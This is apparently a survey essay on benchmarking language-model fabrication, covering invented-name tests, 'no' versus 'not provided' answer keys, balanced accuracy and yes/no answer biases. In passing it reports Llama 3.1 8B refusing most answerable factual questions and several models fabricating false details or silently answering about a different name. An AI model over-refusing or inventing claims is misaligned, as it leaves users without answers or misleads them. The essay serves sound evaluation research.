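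The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names, for example by admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typing error. Jung and Gonen measured the difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each type of abstention. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two groups have no type of abstention in common. The median was 0.09 between invented and rare names and 0.43 between invented and common ones. The most likely explanation is that models react to unfamiliar names and cannot tell whether they are invented or just rare. An abstention on an invented name is therefore weak evidence that the model has recognised it as invented.

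The three models that did best on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real names. Bang and colleagues had already found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of their questions about facts from Wikipedia, which was very likely in its training data, while GPT-4o refused 4%. Llama's low fabrication rate in PhantomBench is therefore probably due in large part to a general tendency to abstain.

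A reply that abstains can still contain false claims, and a score that records only whether the model abstained counts such a reply as a success. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. One reply from Qwen 3 8B expressed doubt that there had been a "Delta Air train crash" but went on to describe a Delta plane that a train derailment had supposedly grounded in 2017.

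### What goes wrong

A careful search can only show that a name was unused on the day of the search. An unused package name can quickly become a real one, because attackers register names that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install the packages. An invented name can also match a real one by chance. Dasu and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope. A package of that name has existed since 2015, but it is for unrelated statistical work. Glockner and colleagues used Wikipedia to check names, but it covers only well-known ones, and they acknowledge that NeoQA may contain some real names.

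Conversely, a model can treat a name as real although nobody has used it. Nutter and colleagues searched the web for each of their made-up names and found no match. They then measured how strongly two models leaned towards "real" when completing sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". Llama-3.3-70B did not place five of the 156 candidates on the correct side of 50%. Four were made-up names, and the fifth was a fictional one that it scored at about 50%. Nutter and colleagues dropped all five, although Qwen3-14B had classified every candidate correctly.

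Dropping invented names that the model took for real made sense when the purpose was to measure how far training shifts a model from a clean starting point. In a test for fabrication it would be a mistake, because those names are the most likely to reveal the problem, and removing them would raise the model's score. Evaluators should use searches and reference lists to check whether a name exists, regardless of how the model under test responds to it.

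#### Names that are too general

A name may appear in no text and still be too vague to refer to one particular thing. Jung and Gonen had two people rate how specific a sample of names sounded, from 1 for a general phrase to 5 for a proper name. Invented events and other such names averaged 2.64, compared with 3.62 for rare real ones. Ratings of invented and rare real terms did not differ significantly. "Delta Air train crash", for example, reads more like a description of an accident than the name of one. If a model finds a real accident that matches the description, its answer may be reasonable, but it will still be scored as a fabrication.

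#### Silent correction

Models sometimes replace an invented name with a similar real one and answer about the real one. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model may explain the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. The explanation may be correct, but the user can easily miss that it describes something else. Jung and Gonen exclude these cases from their definition of fabrication because they can't tell whether the model has made anything up, and they found no reliable way to count them.

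They could estimate a related error, in which the model corrects the invented name to a similar real one. Among the fabricated replies that didn't repeat the invented name, they found 327 with a name that differed from it by only a few letters and occurred in Dolma. Counting all of these as abstentions would lower the overall fabrication rate by only 0.45 percentage points on average.

When a name is misspelled, the right response is sometimes to correct it. Dasu and colleagues included misspelled names of real packages and gave models credit for using the correct package. The models avoided fabrication on 86% of these requests, but they made up code for 94% of requests with well-formed package names that didn't exist in npm, the main JavaScript registry. An evaluator who invents names by changing a letter or two in real ones would mostly be testing spelling correction.

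#### Leakage into later models

Once an invented name is on the web, chatbots may pick it up in training or through a web search. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that the team uploaded two fake studies about it to a preprint server. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT might later have pointed to bixonimania when a user described itchy eyes and pink eyelids. A specific answer about bixonimania therefore no longer shows that the model made the answer up, since it may be repeating the fake studies.

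Training on invented material can also affect names that the material doesn't contain. Nutter and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about a fictional company and its AI system, a common way to give a model a chosen belief for research. Afterwards, the models were more likely to treat unrelated made-up names as real. For Qwen3-14B, the average probability of "real" for such names rose from about 6% to about 60%. This training was concentrated and applied to a finished model, so a few leaked test questions among trillions of words would hardly have the same effect. Training an earlier version of the model and then transferring the changes reduced the problem by more than half on average.

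Evaluators protect their invented names in two ways. Roig generates new test material, as do Bang and colleagues, so a leaked list soon loses its value. Jung and Gonen's program can also do this, and they will need it because they plan to publish their invented names, which a search of newer web text would then find. Results from different years are harder to compare when the questions change, although Roig found that the best models' accuracy varied by less than 2% across four newly generated sets of documents. Glockner and colleagues wanted a fixed test that would allow comparisons over time, so they published NeoQA in encrypted form to keep its text out of training data. Encryption doesn't protect the questions that evaluators send to a commercial model, whose provider may store them.

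## Errors in the answer key and the line between "no" and "not provided"

When a question asks about a name that the source never mentions, the evaluator has to decide whether to record "no" or "not provided" as the correct answer. In the news item about the military exercise, the soldiers come from the United States, Albania, Croatia and Macedonia. GPT-4 wrote a question for Zhang and colleagues asking whether the French military also took part, and recorded "no" as the answer, but a careful reader could also reply that the item doesn't provide the answer. If the key contains the wrong answer, the most careful readers lose points.

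The case for "no" is based on how reporters write lists. A reporter who names the countries in a joint exercise normally names all of them or adds a phrase such as "among others". France has a larger army than Albania, Croatia or Macedonia, so a reporter would be unlikely to name those three and leave out France. Most people who had read the item would say no if a friend asked whether the French took part.

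The case for "not provided" is that nothing in the item excludes France. The embassy may have named only the countries whose troops had arrived by Tuesday, or an editor may have shortened the list. A later report of a French unit would make the item incomplete but not false, whereas a report that the exercise began on Wednesday would contradict it.

### Closed-world and open-world readings

Database researchers have dealt with the same choice since the 1970s. Under the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter described in 1978, a statement is false if the database neither contains nor implies it. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown. People read a railway timetable under the closed-world assumption, because a train that isn't listed doesn't run. Mathematics mostly uses the open-world assumption, as *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) points out, because failing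 to prove a statement doesn't make it false.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives an example from software in which a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that the service passed its tests but contains nothing about approval. From the same facts, the answer to whether it may go live is "unknown" under the open reading and "false" under the closed one. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the office enters every approval in the record, which the facts about the service don't settle.

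A reader who applies the closed reading to a whole text can never answer "not provided". *ProofWriter* (2020), a collection of reasoning problems, uses both readings, and only the open one allows the answer "Unknown". Someone who applied the closed reading to the whole news item would have to deny that the exercise was training for peacekeeping, flood relief, combat or anything else. Zhang and colleagues want about a third of the answers to be "not provided", so they can't intend the closed reading for everything. They may intend it for lists of participants, but they don't state this in their prompt.

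The local closed-world assumption applies the closed reading to some kinds of fact and the open reading to the rest. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) calls the two pure readings somewhat extreme. Not everything missing from a database or a news item is false, but many statements are missing because they are known to be false.

Published tests differ on the correct answer when a question names someone who isn't in the documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such names in questions whose answer is "no", while Roig records "unknown" for a landlord who appears in none of the documents. "Unknown" assumes that the documents may be incomplete. But Roig's benchmark also asks how many leases a landlord has, and the recorded number is correct only if the documents include every lease. If they do, the absent landlord has no leases.

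The table applies both readings to five questions about the exercise, including the one about the invented Colonel Varn.

| Question | Closed reading | Open reading |
|---|---|---|
| Are Croatian forces taking part? | yes | yes |
| Did the exercise begin on Wednesday? | no | no |
| Did the French military take part? | no | not provided |
| Is the purpose to train for peacekeeping? | no | not provided |
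| Did Colonel Varn command the exercise? | no, or no answer at all | not provided |

The two readings agree wherever the item supports or contradicts the question. Evaluators can therefore avoid most of the dispute by building "no" questions from claims the item contradicts, such as a wrong weekday, and "not provided" questions from names that don't appear in it.

### Questions about someone who does not exist

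The question about Colonel Varn is harder because it assumes that he exists. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1905, when Bertrand Russell discussed the sentence "The present King of France is bald". According to Russell, the sentence asserts that France has exactly one king and that he is bald. France has no king, so the sentence is false. By the same reasoning, it's false that Colonel Varn commanded the exercise, and the right answer is "no".

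Russell also saw that the denial is ambiguous. "The present King of France is not bald" is false if it means that there is a king with hair, and true if it only means that there is no bald king. Answering "no" about Colonel Varn is correct only in the second sense. A user could easily take it in the first sense and conclude that Varn exists but someone else was in command.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that people who use such a sentence take the king's existence for granted rather than assert it, so if there is no king, what they say is neither true nor false. On this view, both "yes" and "no" are wrong answers about Colonel Varn. "Not provided" doesn't quite fit either, because it suggests that there is a fact about Varn which the source leaves out. The most helpful reply would be that the article mentions no such person, but a model limited to three fixed answers can't give it.

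In a test with a source, this dispute matters only under the closed reading. Under the open reading, a Colonel Varn whom the article doesn't mention may have been in command. The evaluator knows that Varn is invented, but the answerer has only the article and so can justify only "not provided". If the article named another commander, "no" would be the natural answer, since an exercise normally has only one commander.

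Rewording a question can remove its false assumption. Sulem and colleagues note that a question asking for a name or place may have no answer, while its yes/no form has the answer "no". In their example, Jane is a native of Los Angeles. "Which French town was Jane born in?" would have no answer because it falsely assumes she was born in France. "Was Jane born in France?" doesn't assume this, so it can be answered "no".

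Evaluators can also give such questions their own label. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024), which is about questions on images, separates questions about non-existent objects from those that nobody could answer and those for which the image shows too little. A test based on a text could offer "the text mentions no such person" as a fourth answer. Evaluators could then check the answer key with a word search, but the extra option would also alert the model that some names are invented.

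### Three labels in other tests

Research on textual entailment, which studies whether one sentence follows from another, uses the same three options. The first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral. Sulem and colleagues point out that these labels correspond one to one with "yes", "no" and "IDK".

Entailment researchers have also had trouble separating contradiction from neutrality. In an example from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific Ocean contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic if both describe the same event, but not if there were two boats. Always assuming a single event, however, would make a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradict one about someone having a sandwich for lunch.

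*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) extended the task to more abstract writing, such as government documents. The researchers were surprised to find that the problem was not a major one and that annotators agreed well. People evidently share a convention about such sentences, but a language model that writes questions may not follow it, and the model that answers them may follow a different one.

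*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) has more explicit rules. Its annotators wrote 185,445 claims, many by altering facts from Wikipedia, and labelled each as supported, refuted or "not enough info". Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose "not enough info" for the claim that Shakira is Canadian, even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because people can have two citizenships. Similarly, an article that describes someone as an actor doesn't refute the claim that the person is a lawyer, and a list of someone's films may be incomplete. A different value refutes a claim only if there can be just one correct value, as with a place of birth.

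This rule settles the questions about the exercise. An exercise can have only one starting day, so "Tuesday" rules out Wednesday, but it can have any number of participants, so the list of four countries doesn't rule out France. The answer can also be "no" when the name in the question is absent from the text. The answer to "Did the French embassy make the announcement?" is "no" because, according to the item, the U.S. embassy made it. Sulem and colleagues made some of their "no" questions in a similar way, by asking whether an event happened at a randomly chosen place or time. Even if the chosen place isn't in the text, "no" is correct when the text gives a different one, because an event normally happens in one place.

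FEVER's guidelines aren't entirely consistent, however, because annotators must also ask themselves whether the evidence gives them stronger reason to believe the claim true or false. A list of four countries is some reason to believe that France did not take part, so an annotator relying only on this question could mark French participation as refuted. Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims and reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Thorne and colleagues consider this encouraging for such a complex task, but it means that trained people with written guidelines still disagreed fairly often. Still, when Thorne and colleagues checked 227 of the final labels, they found only four that were wrong according to the guidelines.

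Other collections contain more errors. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed questions already labelled "yes" or "no" in two collections. They judged 9% of those from TyDi QA and 13% of those from BoolQ to be unanswerable. One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage about these games never mentions Australia. As with the French troops, the omission could suggest a "no", but it isn't clear.

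Sulem and colleagues added unanswerable questions to BoolQ by pairing existing questions with different passages that had as many of the same nouns and verbs as possible. For example, they paired a question about whether people make a new Lombardi Trophy every year with a passage explaining that the Super Bowl winner receives the trophy each year. They checked 200 of these pairs and found that 93% to 95% were unanswerable. But they kept BoolQ's "yes" and "no" labels, so any errors in those carried over.

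### An experiment with model-written keys

Errors can be much more frequent when a language model writes both the questions and the key. The best evidence comes from *Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), which compares a source with a translation, summary or clinical note made from it. A model writes questions from each text, and a judge answers them from the other text with "YES", "NO" or "IDK". Every question is supposed to have the answer "yes" in the text it comes from.

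To test whether this restriction was useful, Raha and colleagues ran an ablation on a collection of translated news articles. One prompt asked for ten questions per document, all with the answer "yes". The other asked for ten questions per document with equal numbers of all three answers. A model then answered each question using the document it was written from, so its answers should have matched the recorded ones.

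| Recorded answer | Questions | Answer on re-checking |
|---|---|---|
| yes (prompt for "yes" only) | 6,141 | 99.4% still "yes", 27 "no", 7 "IDK" |
| no (mixed prompt) | 1,845 | 5.6% changed to "yes" |
| IDK (mixed prompt) | 1,021 | 22.3% still "IDK", 357 "yes", 436 "no" |

The question writer produced almost twice as many "no" questions as "IDK" questions. If the mixed prompt produced about as many questions as the other one, more than half of its questions had the answer "yes". GPT-4 also produced unequal numbers with Zhang and colleagues' prompt.

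Raha and colleagues think that a model given a document can't easily write questions that go beyond that document. They think it instead writes ambiguous questions about related matters, which the re-check correctly answers from the context. This is a good explanation for the 357 questions that changed to "yes", since the documents presumably stated or implied the answer.

The unclear line between the two labels may also explain why 436 questions changed to "no". The answering prompt reserves "IDK" for questions that the text can't answer, but gives no rule for a name missing from a list. The writer might have asked about French troops and recorded "IDK", while the answerer took the list to be complete and replied "no". The answer would then have changed although neither had misread the text. It is unclear how many of the 436 changed for this reason, because a model rather than a person re-checked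 the answers.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose an evaluator used questions like these in equal thirds, with the writer's answers as the key. A faultless reader would lose a point wherever the key is wrong and could score at most about 72%:

$$\frac{0.994 + 0.944 + 0.223}{3} \approx 0.72$$

This calculation assumes that the re-check is always right, so that every changed answer is an error in the key. It also assumes that the mixed prompt's "yes" questions are as reliable as those from the "yes"-only prompt, and that the writer's error rates stay the same when it has to produce equal numbers. The value for "no" questions, 0.944, leaves out any that changed to "IDK", so 72% is an upper limit. If a fifth of the "no" questions had changed to "IDK", the limit would drop to about 65%.

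A model could exceed this limit only by giving the same wrong answers as the question writer, so the test would favour models that resemble the writer. On the third of the questions whose keyed answer is "not provided", a perfect reader would score 22%, while a program that always printed "not provided" would score 100%. An evaluator who calculated the fabrication rate from these questions would conclude that the perfect reader makes up answers 78% of the time.

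The first assumption might be wrong, and the writer's "IDK" labels might have been mostly correct. In that case, the model that re-checked them would have wrongly given definite answers to as many as 793 questions that couldn't be answered from the documents. That would be a serious problem for the framework, because its scores for omissions and made-up content depend on how often the judge answers "IDK". A judge that rarely gives that answer when information is missing would make both scores too high.

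### Should every question have the answer "yes"?

Raha and colleagues conclude that reliable cross-examination requires questions with only "yes" answers. They have a good case for questions that measure the quality of a text, because the answer key contains hardly any errors and the judge can still answer "no" or "IDK" when it reads the other text. In one of their examples, a French translation of an article about bats turned the bats into mice. One question based on the translation asks whether special recorders track the activities of mice, and the judge correctly answers "no" from the English article.

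But a program that always printed "yes" would score 100% on the same check, so the 99.4% doesn't show that the judge can read. The procedure for choosing a judge has the same weakness. Raha and colleagues had five models write questions with the answer "yes" and answer one another's questions from the source documents. They preferred models that rarely disagreed with the majority, and chose DeepSeek-V3, which differed from it on less than 0.4% of questions in every main task. A program that always answered "yes" would probably also have rarely disagreed, because the majority answer was nearly always "yes".

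DeepSeek-V3 clearly isn't such a program, since it gave weak translations much lower scores than good ones. A milder bias would be harder to notice. Raha and colleagues also compared the framework's results with 449 factual errors that people had marked in summaries, and it detected 298 of them (66%). It could have missed the others because no question covered them or because the judge wrongly said "yes". Measuring how often the judge does this requires questions for which "yes" is known to be wrong.

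The ablation provides much weaker evidence against "no" questions than against "IDK" questions. Only 5.6% of the "no" questions changed to "yes", which is less than the 9% to 13% of questions that annotators found unanswerable in the collections written by people. The poor result for "IDK" questions also applies only to those that a model wrote while reading the document. Sulem and colleagues made theirs by swapping passages, which gave the right label at least 93% of the time. It therefore makes sense to keep "yes" questions for the main score and to test the judge separately with a smaller set of false questions whose answers people have checked.

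### How to repair a key

#### A written rule

The simplest repair is to write down where "no" ends and "not provided" begins. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, labels a claim "Supported" if it follows from the recorded facts, "Contradictory" if its negation follows, and "Unknown" if neither follows. For every "Unknown" claim, the researchers also note which fact is missing and how the record could be completed to make the claim true or false.

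An evaluator can apply this to a news item by adding a sentence and checking whether it contradicts the item. Both "French troops will join on Friday" and "No other country is taking part" are compatible with the item about the exercise, so the answer to the question about French troops is "not provided". "The exercise began on Wednesday" contradicts the item, so the answer to the question about Wednesday is "no". If the evaluator keeps the two compatible sentences with the answer key, anyone can check the decision later. The study also rejects faulty items, such as those with invalid source records, instead of relabeling them "Unknown".

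The question writer and the answerer both need the rule in their prompts, but some models don't follow it reliably. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models 320 small cases, each under an open, a closed and a local closed rule. In 192 of the cases, the right answer depended on the rule. Llama 4 Maverick answered 99% of these correctly under all three rules, but Llama 4 Scout only 18%. The models had the most trouble with the local closed rule, which treats only some kinds of fact as complete. Under this rule, Mistral Medium 3.5 was always right when the missing fact was of an incomplete kind, but only 57% of the time when it was of a complete kind, because it often said "unknown" when the rule required "false".

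A program that always applied the same reading would still get 70% of the answers right, because many don't depend on the rule. Evaluators who want to know whether a model follows their rule should therefore ask the same question under different rules. For models like the six tested, the open rule is the safer choice, because accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% under it and from 69% to almost 100% under the closed rule. The strongest models may do better, since none of the six came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The cases in ClosureBench also come from templates.

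#### A second answerer

An evaluator can also have a second model answer each question and discard those where its answer differs from the key. At the rate in Raha and colleagues' experiment, an evaluator would need to start with about 4,500 "IDK" questions to keep 1,000. The second model should be different from the one that wrote the questions, because two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

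Discarding every disagreement can also spoil the test. If the second answerer tends to say "yes", it will disagree with the key on the false questions that would have revealed this tendency. The filter then removes those questions, and other models with the same bias pass. It's better to have people review the disagreements, or at least a sample of them.

#### Human checks

People need practice with such decisions too. For *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), researchers classified why questions had no answer. At first they agreed on roughly 70% of the questions. After discussing 100 examples and clearing up common confusions, they agreed on over 90% of new questions. Evaluators should therefore discuss a first batch before they rely on individual judgments.

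They should also check the questions for each answer separately. In Raha and colleagues' experiment, almost all the known errors were in the "IDK" group, and an average over all questions would have made them look less serious. A random sample of 100 questions for each answer gives a rough estimate of its error rate. If five of the 100 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%.

#### Keys made before the text

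A program can avoid many errors in the answer key by creating the facts before the text. When Roig's program leaves the pet clause out of a lease, it records "N/A" as the answer to a question about the pet deposit. The evaluator still has to decide that "N/A" is the right answer for a missing clause, but the program then applies that decision consistently to every document.

Even such keys aren't always right. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) reports six problems in ProofWriter whose recorded answer is "unknown" although the statement can be proved true or false. A program that searches for proofs can help check any key that consists of formal rules. News articles would first have to be translated into logic, which can introduce new errors.

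#### Merging the two labels

Often the evaluator only wants to know whether the source supports a statement, so "no" and "not provided" can count as the same answer. *TRUE* (2022), which compares methods for checking factual consistency, treats supported claims from FEVER as consistent and all others as inconsistent. Under this scheme, both disputed answers to the question about French troops are correct, and only "yes" is wrong.

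Merging "no" and "IDK" into one answer would raise the highest score a faultless reader could get in Raha and colleagues' experiment from 72% to about 86%. The 436 questions that changed from "IDK" to "no" would no longer count as errors, but the 357 that changed from "IDK" to "yes" still would. The new limit would not depend on how many "no" questions changed to "IDK".

A merged score, however, can't distinguish a summary that contradicts its source from one that adds to it. But keeping the labels separate only helps if the scoring formula handles both properly. Raha and colleagues define consistency as the share of questions from the new text that the judge does not answer with "IDK". In the example with the bats, the judge answers "yes" to three of the ten questions from the translation, "no" to three and "IDK" to four, so the formula gives 60%. Their worked example gives 30% because it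 also counts the "no" answers as failures. The lower figure is more sensible, because the formula gives a translation a higher score when the judge labels an error a contradiction instead of an unsupported addition.

Merging "no" and "not provided" into "not supported" can also raise the score a program gets by guessing. If the key originally had equal numbers of "yes", "no" and "not provided", a program that always prints "not supported" scores 67% after the merge.

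## Why the answers are balanced

A program that always gives the same answer earns a point whenever that answer is correct. Evaluators balance the answer key so that always giving one answer scores no higher than always giving another.

Suppose the key contains "yes", "no" and "not provided" in the shares $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. A blind guesser, who reads neither the source nor the questions, gives these answers in the shares $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. Because the guess has nothing to do with the question, the probability that both the guess and the key are "yes" is $p_1q_1$. Adding the other two answers gives

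$$\text{expected accuracy} = p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 + p_3q_3$$

If the three answers are equally common, every $p$ is one third, so the sum is one third of $q_1+q_2+q_3$. The guesser's shares, $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, always add up to 1, so expected accuracy is one third whatever the guesser does. If the answers are not equally common, the best blind strategy is to give the most common one every time. The table shows this for two tests of nine questions.

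| Guesser's habit | Three of each answer | Five "yes", three "no", one "not provided" |
|---|---|---|
| always "yes" | 33% | 56% |
| always "no" | 33% | 33% |
| always "not provided" | 33% | 11% |
| each answer a third of the time | 33% | 33% |
| same shares as the key | 33% | 43% |

The formula applies only to guesses that ignore the question. A model that answers "yes" to whatever sounds plausible can still score above one third on a perfectly balanced answer key.

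### Balanced accuracy

An evaluator can also leave the key unbalanced and correct for this in the score. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure of that name for choosing language-model judges. It is the average of the accuracies on each answer class. With $k$ possible answers, and $r_i$ for the share of questions with correct answer $i$ that the answerer gets right,

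$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

A blind guesser who says "yes" 70% of the time gets 70% of the "yes" questions right, however many there are. So $r_i$ equals $q_i$ for every answer, the $r_i$ sum to 1, and balanced accuracy is $1/k$. On the test with five "yes" answers in nine, a program that always says "yes" gets 100%, 0% and 0% on the three classes, which averages 33%. Balanced accuracy therefore protects against blind guessing even when some answers are more common than others. When all answers are equally common, it is the same as accuracy.

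The difference can be large when a language model serves as judge. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so plain accuracy hides the problem:

| Judge | Valid comments accepted | Invalid comments rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
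|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts everything unread | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50% |
| typical judge, at the limits above | 96% | 25% | 91% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% | 69% |

Accuracy ranks the three in exactly the opposite order from balanced accuracy, and puts the judge that reads nothing first.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best judge for ranking other models 75% of the time, compared with 68% when choosing by plain accuracy. The researchers consider a balanced test set ideal but hard to obtain, because evaluators don't know the right labels while they collect examples, and rare failures take a lot of effort to find. Evaluators who write their own false questions can balance their test set more easily, since they choose the answer before they write the question.

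Using equal numbers of each kind of question mainly makes the three accuracy estimates equally precise. Suppose a model gets 80% right on each kind. With 30 questions of each, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points for all three estimates. If the evaluator splits the same 90 questions into 50, 30 and 10, the margins are about 11, 14 and 25 points. The margin for balanced accuracy grows from about 8 to 10 points, and the evaluator would need about 138 questions in the uneven proportions to bring it back to 8.

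Even then, equal numbers are best only if the model does about equally well on each kind. If it gets 98% of the "yes" questions right but 60% of the "not provided" ones, its results vary much more on the second kind, so the most precise estimate of balanced accuracy needs about three and a half times as many "not provided" questions as "yes" questions.

### Which way models lean

A guesser that ignores the question is an extreme case. Real models process the question but still tend to favor one answer, and researchers have found biases in both directions.

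In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun tested five models for a lean toward "yes" by asking them the same questions in different wordings. The questions came from nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral wording asked, for example, what kind of clause a text was and offered "Valid" or "Void", while the yes/no wording asked whether the clause was valid. In English, every model answered "no" more often than it chose the equivalent second option in the neutral wording, by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o chose the second option for 1,265 of 3,394 English questions and answered "no" to 2,145 of the same questions. In German, its count fell from 623 to 472, and neither German nor Polish showed a clear pattern across models.

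The five models answered plain yes/no questions in English with "no" more often than their choices between two named options would suggest. Braun concludes that they lean toward the word "no", whatever it means. He bases this on a further wording, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. But the counts fit better with a tendency to reject whichever option the question names. With the neutral wording, which named both options, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times, so a consistent model would have said "no" to the "disagree" questions 2,129 times. GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. All five therefore rejected the named option more often even when that took a "yes". The neutral wording always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option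 could explain part of the shift.

A model's answers can lean toward a particular word, a particular judgment, or both. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models judged whether a text was positive, with "Yes" meaning positive in one condition and "No" meaning positive in another. The models leaned toward the word "No" and, separately, toward negative judgments, although the lean toward negative judgments was barely distinguishable from zero.

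#### Word, position and verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the possible causes with 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. The trials covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, most of which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Huang asked each model, in separate requests, whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. A model with a settled view should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the list of permitted answers.

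For each order, let $d$ be the probability that the model endorses the action when endorsing it takes a "yes", minus the probability when it takes a "no". A consistent model gets 0, one that always says "yes" gets +1, and one that always says "no" gets −1. The values for the two orders then give two separate pulls:

$$\text{word} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2} \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

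Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had a value of −0.91 when "yes" came first, which Huang splits into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. The model was biased toward "no" and toward whichever answer came last.

Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and rotated what each letter meant. This isolates a third pull, toward affirming whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a word pull of only −0.03, but its pull toward the affirmative verdict, regardless of which letter represented it, was +0.42, the largest in the study. Huang therefore calls balance "necessary but not sufficient". A yes/no test with an answer key measures only the combined effect of the three pulls, and the result may change if the evaluator switches to lettered options.

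The pulls were strong on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view. If this carries over to questions about texts, a pull should hardly affect the answer to whether the exercise began on Tuesday, but it could decide the answer about the French troops. Reasoning often weakened the pulls without removing them. At the highest reasoning effort in the study, Luna's pull toward the affirmative verdict was still +0.22.

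#### Models that lack the answer

The lean toward "no" may also come from models not knowing the answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, first tested what each model knew, then asked the same questions in two formats, one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other a choice between two statements. The models leaned toward "no" more in the yes/no format, and most of all on questions whose answers they didn't know. Supplying a relevant text and offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduced the lean, while asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase it.

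This is awkward for questions with invented names, because no model has any information about Colonel Varn. A model may answer "no" by default, without having searched the article for him. If the answer key also says "no", the model scores a point.

#### A different direction for each model

An evaluator can't assume that a new model leans toward "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 short problems with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, it follows that someone is probably at a party if they must be there, but not if they only might be. They subtracted each model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" from its accuracy on those whose correct answer was "yes". The difference was positive, indicating a lean toward "yes", for 15 models and negative for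 14. It changed sign even within the Qwen 3 family, from +0.84 for the smallest model to −0.57 at 4 billion parameters, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. The models mostly answered without reasoning first, so these leans may be stronger than in normal use.

Hasan and colleagues summarize each model by its competence floor, the lower of its two class accuracies. The smallest Qwen 3 model answered "yes" to nearly everything and still got 54.8% of the problems right, but its floor was 9.5%. The floor also distinguishes a program that always answers "yes" from one that flips a coin. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50%, but their floors are 0% and 50%. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%.

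A test that contains only false questions can rank models misleadingly. In the same data, on problems without a negation in the question, Granite 3.2 8B, a small model from IBM, was right 91% of the time when the correct answer was "no", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65% of the time. A test made up of these problems would rank Granite well ahead. But when the correct answer was "yes", Granite was right 41% of the time and Sonnet 99%. Averaged over the two classes, Granite scored 66% and Sonnet 82%.

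When the correct answer to false questions is "no", a model that tends to answer "no" appears to read carefully. Only true questions reveal this bias, because the model wrongly answers "no" to many of them too. Similarly, false questions whose correct answer is "not provided" favour models that often abstain, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

Evaluators should write the "no" questions by changing a detail in a true one rather than by adding "not". If the exercise began on Tuesday, they can ask "Did the exercise begin on Wednesday?" The question "Did the exercise not begin on Tuesday?" would partly test how the model interprets the "not". Hasan and colleagues compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" with ones beginning "Is it not correct that", which have the same right answer. Sonnet 4.6 got 79% of the first kind right and 18% of the second, and it answered "yes" to 24% of the first kind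 and 85% of the second. In ordinary conversation, the second wording often invites the listener to agree.

### POPE

The best-known balanced yes/no test is about pictures. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, sometimes describe objects that are not there. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) first measured this by checking captions for absent objects, but the results depended heavily on the instruction. Across four similar requests for a caption, the share of objects mentioned by LLaVA that were absent ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%.

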